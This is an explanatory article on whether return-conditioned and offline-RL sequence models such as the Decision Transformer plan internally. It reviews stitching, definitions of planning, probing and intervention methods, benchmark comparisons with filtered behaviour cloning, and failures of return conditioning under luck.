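# Do return-conditioned and offline-RL sequence models plan internally? The evidence

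## What would count as planning in a sequence model

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) means learning to act well from a fixed set of recorded experience, without further trial and error. One popular approach trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next action in a recorded sequence. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) added the total reward still to come in the recorded run as an input, so that a user could later ask for a high total and get the actions that tend to go with it. These models often act well, but it is much less clear whether they choose actions by considering possible futures or only reproduce what the recordings contain, and good behaviour alone does not settle it.

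### One grid and three recordings

Take a robot in a set of corridors shaped like a plus sign, each arm two cells long from the crossing in the middle. The robot starts at the west end. Every move costs one point. Reaching the east end pays ten points, reaching the south end pays nothing, and a side door next to the starting cell pays three. Any of these ends the episode. The training data hold three episodes:

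| Recorded run | Route | Return | Return-to-go at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| South run | west end, crossing, south end | −4 | −2 |
| East run | north end, crossing, east end | 6 | 8 |
| Side-door run | west end, side door | 2 | (never gets there) |

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lays out in full the standard vocabulary, which fits this task directly. The state is the cell the robot occupies, and an action is a move. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one episode. Its return is the total reward, and the return-to-go is the total reward from a given step onward. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Under the best policy from the west end, the robot walks to the crossing and turns east, for a return of 6, but no recorded trajectory follows that route.

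An imitator learns by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the recorded action from the state. From the west end, one recording goes east and one goes through the side door, so the clone does each half the time. At the crossing it turns south or east with equal probability, so it reaches the east end only by chance, in a quarter of its attempts. A clone that also reads the earlier steps, as a sequence model does, never reaches the east end, because every recorded robot that came from the west turned south. Filtered behaviour cloning first discards low-return trajectories. Without the south run, the clone takes the side door every time and collects 2.

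Return conditioning is a subtler form of imitation. The model receives a target return along with the state, and predicts the action that followed when a recorded run obtained that return. Given a target of 2 at the west end, it should take the side door. The data contain no example of a target of 6 there, since a return of 6 occurs only at the north end. After each move the surrounding program subtracts the reward just received from the target, so a robot that walked to the crossing would arrive with a target of 8 (6 + 1 + 1), which the data pair with a turn to the east. But the model's memory would also contain the walk from the west, which the data pair with a turn to the south, so its next move depends on how the network generalises.

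Temporal-difference (TD) learning can extract the right answer from the same three recordings. It estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s, and updates each estimate from the estimate for the next state. In Q-learning, a common version, the Bellman update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state it leads to, the maximum runs over the actions a′ recorded there, and γ is a discount on later rewards, here simply 1. Working back from the east end, the last move is worth −1 + 10 = 9 and the turn east at the crossing is worth −1 + 9 = 8. One cell earlier the value is 7, and the eastward move out of the west end gets 6, against 2 for the side door. The south run supplied the first half of this path and the east run supplied the rest. Combining parts of different trajectories into behaviour that no single trajectory contains is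 what researchers call stitching. A Monte Carlo learner, which copies the observed return into Q instead of using the next estimate, would give the eastward move −4 and take the side door.

A planner at the west end would compare the routes to the side door (2), the south end (−4) and the east end (6), and go east because of that comparison. An observer could not distinguish it from the TD learner, which at that moment only looks up two stored numbers. Their behavior could differ if someone put a wall across the east arm. The stored 6 would be wrong until further training corrected it, while a planner that detected the wall could recalculate the routes.

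### What stitching does and does not require

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) separates three abilities that people loosely call "stitching": preferring a rare but better path to a common one, evaluating and improving policies other than those that gathered the data, and finding paths between states that no single trajectory connects. The paper focuses on the third, which it defines as combinatorial generalisation. It measures this by comparing performance on state-goal pairs that occur together in training with performance on pairs that a policy cloned from the pooled data could produce, some of which never occur in one trajectory.

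More data of the same kind does not help. If some robots always go from west to south and others always go from north to east, a million recordings still contain no journey from west to east. Supervised learning's guarantees apply to new samples from the training distribution, and a west-to-east journey is outside it. Ghugare and colleagues conclude that there is no reason in principle to expect conditional imitation to stitch, but they do not prove that it cannot.

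The grid also favours TD learning because its two useful runs share a cell. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, call this exact stitching. They reserve "generalised stitching" for cases where the recorded pieces have no common waypoint, which is normal outside small grids (the paths of a fly in a room hardly ever cross). Joining such pieces requires treating similar states alike, which a neural network may do whatever its update rule. In their box-moving tests, where agents gathered their own data, Monte Carlo methods also stitched. TD learning did slightly better, but network size made a much bigger difference. Stitching alone therefore doesn't show that a model learned by TD or that it plans.

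### Three conditions for planning

Decision-time planning means choosing an action by forming possible future courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. Definitions in reinforcement learning have usually assumed an explicit model of the environment on which to run the predictions. The game-playing system MuZero is the standard example, since it learns such a model and runs a tree search over it before each move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a definition that could apply to a network with no such component. Theirs has three conditions:

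- the agent forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
- it evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

The definition does not specify how the agent predicts consequences. It excludes "background planning", in which an agent uses a model during training to improve a policy.

These conditions concern mechanism, but there is a reasonable case for judging planning by behaviour alone. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) considered a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. They saw no good reason to rule this out as planning, and chose to measure planning by its effects. The question is harder for sequence models, because they learn by imitating recordings that a planner may have produced. A model trained this way could still plan, since reproducing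 a planner's moves in unfamiliar positions might require something close to the planner's own computation. However, a purely behavioural standard does not distinguish the TD learner from the planner in the grid until the wall is added. Which of the two a model resembles matters for predicting what it will do in situations its recordings don't cover.

A network can fall well short of the three conditions and still have a world model, meaning information about the state of the environment or about how actions change it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a world model, which approximates what happens under each action, from a planner, which picks actions to serve an objective. It gives video models as an example of world models without planners. In the grid, a network could encode every wall and still take the side door because the recorded robots did.

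Look-ahead goes further by representing particular future moves and using them to choose the present one. If the robot's network already encodes "east at the crossing" while the robot is at the west end, and the robot sets off because of it, that is look-ahead, even if the network never represented the southward turn as an alternative. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they traced a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

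Work on language models often uses "planning" to mean something closer to look-ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the term broad and narrows it to how far ahead a model's computation reaches and whether it registers alternative branches. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter test, which requires an internal feature to encode a word the model has yet to write. Suppressing that feature early must also change the next word and the words in between, and remove the later word. A model that picks its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line is improvising. By this test, the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised a couplet, whereas earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme for the same couplet in advance. The test doesn't require a model to evaluate alternatives, so a model could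 pass it with one fixed idea.

Search that runs outside the network should be counted separately from planning inside it. If a program uses a network to generate fifty candidate routes, scores them and executes the best, the combined system plans, but the network may only predict. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally wraps its network in a tree search, so Jenner and colleagues removed the search to study the network alone, with one pass per position.

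### Evidence from behaviour

One common behavioural test presents the model with new combinations of familiar parts, such as the journey from west to east. A model that succeeds is doing more than replaying whole trajectories, but it need not be planning, because it could succeed using stored values, as the TD learner does.

The other test gives the agent more time. Guez and colleagues added thinking time at the start of levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable, and their network solved considerably more levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation. A lookup table would gain nothing from waiting, so these results suggest that the networks use the time to continue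 a calculation. But Bush and colleagues regard such results as incomplete evidence, because learned heuristics might produce the same improvement. The test also suits recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. A Decision Transformer sends each input through a fixed number of layers, so it has no obvious way to spend longer on the same decision.

### Reading a transformer's activations

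A transformer receives its input as tokens. In a Decision Transformer, each time step supplies three of them: return-to-go, state and action. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares a "query" at one position with "keys" at others and copies over a blend of their contents, weighted by how well they match. Small feed-forward networks (MLPs) then process each position separately. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer predicts the action at the position of the state token, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. The target return is in an earlier token, so it can affect the action only if some attention head carries it to the state token's position. The chess network, by contrast, has one token per square and lets information flow in both directions.

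A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen piece of information from these activations. For the grid, one might record activations at the west end, label each with the turn the robot later took at the crossing, and train the probe to predict that turn. High accuracy is easy to overinterpret, for two reasons.

A probe may compute the later turn itself instead of reading it from the network's plan. If the turn follows from the visible layout, a probe could learn to compute it from any activations that preserve the layout. Bush and colleagues therefore trained matching probes on the raw observation, and Jenner and colleagues also trained theirs on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Such baselines are necessary because even random features hold a good deal of information that a probe can decode, as Belinkov notes in the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Hewitt and Liang's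 *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) adds a check with arbitrary labels, which a probe can only memorise. A trustworthy probe does well on the real labels and badly on the arbitrary ones. The difference can be small, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a probe that scored 97.5% on a real language task and 91.9% on its control.

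A network may also contain the information without using it. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers as input. Its three internal units hold the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the last input alone, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the partial sum, 5, perfectly from the first unit, yet replacing it with any other number leaves the output at 9. Trained networks can carry unused information too, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) warns that a network may encode a property incidentally, without needing it for the task. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude that probes should only generate hypotheses, which other experiments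 then have to confirm.

### Changing the activations

Those other experiments are mostly interventions, which change an activation and observe how the behaviour changes. The crudest is ablation, which sets the activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Ablation removes all the information the activation carried, relevant or not, and can put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

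Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model at the west end with a target return of 6, runs it again with a target of 2, and copies one activation from the second run into the first. If the robot now takes the side door, that activation was necessary for the original choice. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore that choice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these are different questions. If a behaviour needs two components, damaging either one breaks it, but repairing only one of them does not restore it. When either component is enough, damaging one seems harmless because the other can still produce the behaviour. Real networks contain such backups, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a weak result from ablation does not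 prove that a component is unimportant. A patching result holds only for the kinds of input that the experimenter compared.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour in a particular way. Bush and colleagues used the directions from their probes. If a direction that reads out "the agent will go this way" also sends the agent that way when added, the network probably uses what the probe found. Because any large enough addition may disturb a network, they also tested random directions of similar size. In one set of Sokoban levels, these produced the intended detour about 30% of the time. Without that control, a 30% success rate might have been mistaken for evidence that the network uses the probe's direction. For patching and ablation, the equivalent control is to make the same edit elsewhere in the network.

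Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to test with these tools. A probe can find a route in the activations, and steering can show that the route affects behavior, but both results would also appear in a network that produces one good route without evaluating it. Better evidence would be activations that first encode a route blocked by the new wall in the east arm, then switch to another route before the robot has moved from the west end.

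## The Decision Transformer compared with simpler imitation

The Decision Transformer learns by predicting recorded actions, so it may score well by imitating the better recordings rather than by planning. Researchers have tested this by replacing its parts with simpler ones: a small network instead of the transformer, the current state instead of the history, and a filter on the data instead of the target return. The simpler versions score about as well on most of the standard robot benchmarks, and the main exception is Atari games.

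### From a recording to an action

Chen and colleagues first rewrite each recorded episode. In place of the reward at each step they put the return-to-go,

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

where T is the last step, and they lay the episode out as one sequence:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

The Decision Transformer takes returns-to-go (sums of future rewards) as input instead of past rewards, because the user will later want actions that lead to a certain future reward, which past rewards do not specify. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the trajectory to a sentence and the desired return to a prompt.

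The model receives only the last K steps, where K is the context length. Each step has three tokens, one each for the return, state and action, so the input has 3K tokens. Separate linear layers turn returns, states and actions into vectors of equal length, with a convolutional network replacing the linear layer for states that are images. The model adds a learned vector for each time step to that step's three tokens. The tokens then pass through a GPT-style transformer, which predicts each action aₜ.

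For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the loss at each step is

−log p(aₜ | the returns-to-go and states up to step t, and the actions before it)

so it is small when the model gave the recorded action a high probability. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action. Training averages the loss over the steps in the window. Chen and colleagues did not find it necessary to train the model to predict states or returns as well. Nothing in the loss therefore calls for a forecast of what an action will lead to, though a network might still learn to make one if that helped it predict the action.

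In training, the return-to-go comes from the finished recording. At test time the user's target return takes its place, and the surrounding program updates it after each move, as in the grid. Take Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with its usual target of 3,600 and with invented rewards:

1. The program feeds in 3,600 and the starting state s₁, and the model outputs a₁. The simulator carries out a₁ and returns a reward of 2.5 and a new state s₂. The program subtracts the reward, which leaves 3,597.5.
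2. The program feeds in 3,600, s₁, a₁, 3,597.5 and s₂, and the model outputs a₂. This time the reward is 3.0, so the next target is 3,594.5.

The loop continues until the episode ends. With the usual context of 20 steps, the oldest return, state and action drop out of the context at each step from the twenty-first onward.

Each pass through the network produces one action, which the program executes immediately. The program does not generate several continuations and pick the best, so no search happens outside the network. Any planning has to happen within a single pass, and the network has only three transformer layers in the standard setup for the robot benchmarks.

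### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of task. For four Atari games, they trained it on 500,000 steps, a 1% sample of a game-playing agent's training experience. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer.

The simulated-robot experiments used D4RL, a public collection of offline RL datasets in which a score of 100 stands for an expert policy. Its main tasks are Hopper, the two-legged Walker and HalfCheetah, and each comes with several datasets. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert. "Medium-replay" data contain everything an agent did while training up to that level, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert runs. The experiments added a fourth task, Reacher, in which an arm has to reach a goal.

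The third task, Key-to-Door, is a grid world in which the agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room and reach a door in the last. The agent gets a reward only if it reaches the door with the key. The recorded trajectories are random walks.

The main rival was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a TD method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low so as not to overrate actions that the data do not cover. The paper also compared the model with behaviour cloning on all the data and on the best fraction of it:

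| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Robots, medium and medium-replay (average) | 56.1 | 43.5 | 39.5 | 56.7 |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 random walks | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |

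In the last column, the filter keeps the top 10% of the data by episode return, except in Key-to-Door, where it keeps only the successful walks.

The paper's main claim was that a model without TD learning could match or beat the best TD methods. Over the nine D4RL datasets for Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. Chen and colleagues had taken the CQL scores from earlier publications, and the lead disappeared when Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, ran CQL themselves on a corrected version of the datasets. CQL scored 97.8 on Hopper medium-replay, compared with 48.6 in the original comparison, and 86.1 on Walker medium-replay, compared with 26.7. The Decision Transformer's scores on those two datasets were 82.7 and 66.6.

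The comparison with filtered cloning matters more for the question of planning. Chen and colleagues included it to test whether their model was in effect cloning a subset of the data. On the robot tasks excluding Reacher, the Decision Transformer averaged 61.7 and cloning the top 10% averaged 61.6. On Reacher, filtered cloning did better on the replay data. Chen and colleagues conclude that their model can focus on a particular subset after training on all the data.

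Solving Key-to-Door isn't strong evidence of foresight, even though the agent has to fetch a key two rooms before using it. Filtered cloning solved the task as well as the Decision Transformer did. The agent picked up the key in every successful random walk, so a model that copies only successful walks will pick it up too. CQL failed because it had to pass value estimates back over many steps.

The team also trained a variant of the model to predict the return, and its estimate of the chance of reward changed when the agent took the key. Such an estimate is part of what a network would need to evaluate a plan. However, this variant was trained to produce the estimate, and the experiment did not examine whether the estimate affected the choice of action.

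### Removing the transformer and the history

Emmons and colleagues asked how much of the complexity was necessary. Their network has two hidden layers, each 1,024 units wide, and no memory. It takes the current state and a desired outcome as input, and learns to predict the recorded action through supervised learning. In one version, RvS-R, the outcome is the average reward per step over the rest of the episode. In the other, RvS-G, it is a goal state, such as a location in a maze.

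RvS-R averaged 54.7 on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, which here include recordings of random behaviour, compared with 57.0 for the Decision Transformer, 56.2 for filtered cloning and 63.0 for the re-run CQL. Removing attention and history therefore lowered the average by about two points. Chen and colleagues had also tried a plain network without history and found it worse. Emmons and colleagues suspect that earlier work had not combined enough network capacity with enough regularisation. They base this on their own tests, in which larger networks generally did better and dropout, which randomly disables units during training, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

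The gap was much larger on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal in a maze. RvS-G averaged 53.5, filtered cloning 41.4, RvS-R 25.6 and the Decision Transformer 19.8. This comparison was less even than the locomotion one, because RvS-G received the coordinates of the goal, and Emmons and colleagues carefully tuned their own methods and the cloning baselines but ran the Decision Transformer with default settings. Still, filtered cloning scored about twice as high as the Decision Transformer, and neither received the goal as input.

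Emmons and colleagues also examined how RvS-R used its target on Walker's medium-expert data, which contain one group of mediocre runs and one group of good ones. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. Targets between those two did not produce intermediate returns, because the network reproduced one group or the other. They describe this as mimicking a subset of the demonstrations without explicitly filtering them. The Decision Transformer followed its target more closely in some of the original tests, including on Walker's medium-replay data, which cover a wider range of returns.

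*How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues, 2022) kept the history but replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. On expert recordings of balancing a simulated pendulum, the LSTM version earned 985 of a possible 1,000, the Decision Transformer 455 and plain cloning 62. The sequence seems to have helped here, but attention did not. Changing the target return had no visible effect on either sequence model. The expert balancing recordings all earned practically the same return, so training on them may have done little to teach the models to use the target.

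In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) replaced attention with a filter that mixes information only from neighbouring steps. They reported state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks with fewer computing resources. One would expect this change to hurt a model that used its long context to plan far ahead.

The past targets in the sequence are also dispensable in theory. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that two successive returns-to-go differ only by the reward that the agent has just received:

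R̂ₜ − R̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ

Given the latest target, the older ones therefore add only a record of past rewards. If the states and actions already determine the situation, that record doesn't help in choosing an action. Wang and colleagues removed the returns from the transformer's input and used the latest one to adjust its output just before the action prediction. Scores on nine D4RL datasets rose by about 10%, although almost half of the total gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Only blocking attention to the old returns changed scores little. The redesigned model's transformer processes the whole history without any information about the target, which enters only through a single linear layer at the end. Any planning towards a particular return would have to happen in the computation left after the target enters, and the model still outperforms the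 original.

### Sparse rewards and poor data

The case for the Decision Transformer is stronger when rewards are rare or the recorded data is poor. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues compared it with CQL and behaviour cloning in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), using five training runs per result. They made a sparse-reward version of D4RL by moving each episode's total reward to its last step, leaving the states and actions unchanged. CQL's average score fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. Behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, scored 38.7 on both versions.

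This is probably because TD learning has to carry the final reward back through hundreds of updates, while the return-to-go attaches it to every step from the start. Bhargava and colleagues also found that the Decision Transformer never got worse as they added lower-return recordings, but CQL sometimes did.

The Decision Transformer had a similar advantage on Robomimic, a set of tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects. The recordings for the lifting and can-moving tasks came from a learning agent at various stages of training, so many were poor. With sparse rewards, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 88% of attempts on these tasks, cloning in 57% and CQL in 30%. Cloning did better with human demonstrations. On data from one skilled operator, it averaged 91% across three tasks, compared with 83% for the Decision Transformer.

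For Robomimic, Bhargava and colleagues had set the context length to 1, so the model had no history. In an additional experiment, they also removed the target return, which left a transformer that only clones. On the sparse can-moving task with machine-generated data, success fell from 93% to 49%, below the 65% of an ordinary cloning network. On the human demonstrations, where the returns did not vary, removing the target made almost no difference. The Decision Transformer's advantage on the poor machine-generated data thus came from information about which recordings had gone well, which a filter can also supply.

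Bhargava and colleagues did try cloning on the best fractions of the D4RL data in a separate experiment, and found that it worked best with a fairly small, high-return share. But their main comparisons used cloning on all the data. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward tests with the missing baseline. Their filtered behaviour cloning keeps the top 10% of D4RL trajectories, or the successful ones in Robomimic, and trains a two-layer network on them. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the same filtered data. The D4RL averages were:

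| Sparse-reward recordings | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer on filtered data | Cloning, all data | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 53.9 | 43.9 |
| Medium-replay | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 | 14.6 | 49.0 |
| Medium-expert | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 | 47.7 | 29.4 |
| All nine datasets | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 38.7 | 40.8 |

Filtered cloning scored higher than the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets. On the two Robomimic tasks, it succeeded in 89% of attempts, against 86% for the Decision Transformer. The filtered cloning model had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time. The differences in score are small compared with the variation between training runs, and most of the D4RL lead comes from the medium-replay data, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods perform about equally well.

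Omori and colleagues explain the result with a thought experiment. If the current state, perhaps with a few recent ones, contains everything relevant to the next action, a Decision Transformer without returns should learn much the same policy as ordinary cloning. If the only reward comes at the end, adding the return only labels each recording as good or bad. Asking for a high return should therefore give roughly the same policy as cloning only the good recordings.

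Training the Decision Transformer only on the filtered D4RL data lowered its average score from 75.4 to 72.9, which Omori and colleagues accept as a sign that it also learns from the poor trajectories. But on Robomimic, the filtered version did slightly better, at 91%. Filtering can also remove useful data. In one of the robot-kitchen datasets that Emmons and colleagues tested, every demonstration completes the whole task, and keeping only the top 10% cut the score from 65 to 4.

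### What a tied score leaves open

A small network that copies selected recordings can match the Decision Transformer on these robot benchmarks, so reaching such scores does not require planning, and the scores are not evidence that the Decision Transformer plans. The matching scores don't rule out planning either, because two systems can earn the same return by different computations, as the TD learner and the planner did in the plus-shaped grid before the wall was added.

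The benchmarks may also give a planner little advantage. RvS shows that two hidden layers are enough to get from the state to a fairly good action for the Hopper and Walker robots. This is more telling than the fact that their current state contains all the information needed to choose the next movement, because the same is true of a chess position, where finding a good move can still take a great deal of calculation.

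The Decision Transformer's lead over simple imitation has held up best on Atari. Filtered cloning did badly there, probably because keeping a tenth of an already small sample left only 50,000 steps to learn from. Neither Emmons and colleagues nor Omori and colleagues tested Atari. The lead over unfiltered cloning is less certain, since the cloned network scored higher on Qbert and the Decision Transformer's Breakout score varied by almost 100 points across three training runs.

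History also matters more in these games. Cutting the context to one step lowered the Decision Transformer's score from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. Bhargava and colleagues found the best Atari performance at a context of 64 steps, but no benefit from any history on D4RL. Scale helps too. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained a single model to play up to 46 Atari games at close to human level. Its performance improved more with model size than that of the behaviour cloning and offline RL methods tested alongside it.

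Neither beating nor tying with a behaviour-cloning model settles whether the Decision Transformer plans. The Atari recordings come from an agent at every stage of its training, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the history lets the model recognise which stage's play it is continuing. A model could do that by looking only at past moves.

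## Gambling tasks and the limits of asking for a high return

In the standard robot benchmarks, the same action in the same state has the same result. A sequence of moves that once produced a high return will produce it again, so copying the best recordings is a sound strategy. When outcomes depend on luck, a recording with a high return may contain a bad decision that happened to turn out well. A system that predicts an action's usual result should avoid such decisions, while one that reproduces whatever preceded a high return will repeat them.

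### What a perfectly trained model would do

Suppose a Decision Transformer had unlimited data and learned its training task perfectly. Given a state s and a target return R, it would choose actions in the same proportions as the recordings that passed through s and went on to earn R. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write this ideal policy as

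P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here P(a | s) is how often the data policy (whatever produced the recordings) took action a in state s, and P(R | s, a) is how often a return of R followed that action. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model therefore starts from the recorded behaviour and shifts towards actions that often preceded a return of exactly R.

Take a task with a single decision. A safe action always pays 3. A gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. The data policy chooses each half the time and averages 2. For a target of 10, the safe action gets a weight of 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the gamble gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing by their sum gives the gamble a probability of 1. The same calculation for other targets gives:

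| Target return | Probability of the safe action | Probability of the gamble | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Asking for the highest recorded return yields half of what the data policy earned without a target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a high target favours actions whose returns have a high upper tail, which is a different goal from a high average. For a target of 5, the formula gives zero divided by zero. A real network would still output an action, but its training does not determine which one.

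Asking for 3 solves the problem here, provided the user knows that 3 is the best average available. In some tasks, no target works. One of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples has two actions that each return either 1 or 0. Suppose the better action returns 1 in 90% of cases but the data policy takes it only 10% of the time, while the worse action returns 1 in 10% of cases and is taken 90% of the time. Each action then accounts for a return of 1 in 9% of all recordings, so a model asked for 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. Always taking the better action would average 0.9. The only other target, 0, makes the model favour the worse action.

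Choosing the gamble in the first example doesn't show that a model fails to plan. A planner told to get exactly 10 would also gamble, because no other action can return 10. A better test is a task with both a guaranteed and a risky way to get the requested return.

### Luck in the recordings

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built such a task in *You Can't Count on Luck*, with three actions that the data policy takes equally often. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of large losses the other half, and the third is also a losing gamble. Of the recorded episodes with a return of exactly 1, two thirds contain the certain action and one third the risky one. A perfectly trained model with a target of 1 therefore takes the risky action a third of the time, and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. A planner aiming for 1 would take the certain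 action every time.

The ideal model gives the certain action extra weight because it is more likely to succeed, but doesn't always choose it. Always taking the model's most probable action would help here, but it would fail if the data policy had taken the risky action more than twice as often as the certain one, because most of the successes would then come from the risky action.

More data does not help, because it only makes the estimates of the same proportions more precise. Selecting recordings by their outcome removes the attempts in which the gamble lost, so the gamble always wins in the recordings that remain. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could produce such a set of recordings in the real environment. They also found that training on all of a 5-million-step dataset instead of 5% of it made no difference to the return-conditioned model.

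They prove that a trained model can reliably achieve a target only if knowing the target says nothing extra about how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. In symbols, for a target z,

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z)

Total return usually fails this condition, since knowing that an episode earned 10 reveals that the gamble won. Their method, ESPER, replaces each recording's return with an average that passes it:

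1. A network reads each complete trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the environment's next state. A cluster can then encode what the agent did but not how lucky it was.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

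In the example with the safe 3, the gamble's wins and losses would fall into one cluster with an average of 1. No recording would then be labeled 10, so a request for the highest label, 3, would select the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared the methods on their gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent leaves the rightmost column unblocked 20% of the time, and some of the data come from a player that always drops its pieces there. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, the agent earns 1 for making a tile of 128. The table gives average returns with the best target for each method, and the maximum is 1 throughout:

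| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The text of the paper reports a much lower maximum average for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, 0.2, so the size of that gain is uncertain. ESPER scored higher than either figure.

ESPER uses its model of the environment only to label the training data. The final policy still acts in a single pass, and Paster and colleagues found that a small feed-forward network was enough for strong results on these tasks. Better labels improved the decisions without adding computation when the policy acts. This is closer to the background planning that Bush and colleagues exclude from their definition than to decision-time planning.

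Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) offer a second remedy in *Dichotomy of Control*. They object that ESPER handles random state changes but not random rewards, and that two very different behaviours can share a label if their average returns match. Their model conditions on a learned summary z of the coming steps. A training constraint requires z to carry no information about the next reward or next state beyond what the history and current action give. At the start of an episode, the method samples many values of z, uses a separate network to estimate the average return of each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

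In the two-action task where the better action is rare in the data, return conditioning and filtered cloning favored neither action at any setting, while the new method came close to the optimum. In FrozenLake, a grid where the agent often slips sideways, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain cloning when the data policy acted at random 70% of the time, but the new method still learned a reasonable policy. The new method compares possible futures outside the policy network, so its success isn't evidence of planning inside the network.

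### When asking for the best return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove that return conditioning can find the best policy under certain conditions. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy. Let f(s) be the target that the surrounding program supplies in state s, and let an episode have H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The theorem requires:

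- **Coverage:** from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earned exactly the requested return.
- **Near-determinism:** each action in each state has one usual reward and next state, and anything else happens with a probability of at most ε.
- **Consistency:** the target falls by each reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r.

The average return then falls short of the requested one by at most

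ε (1/α + 2) H²

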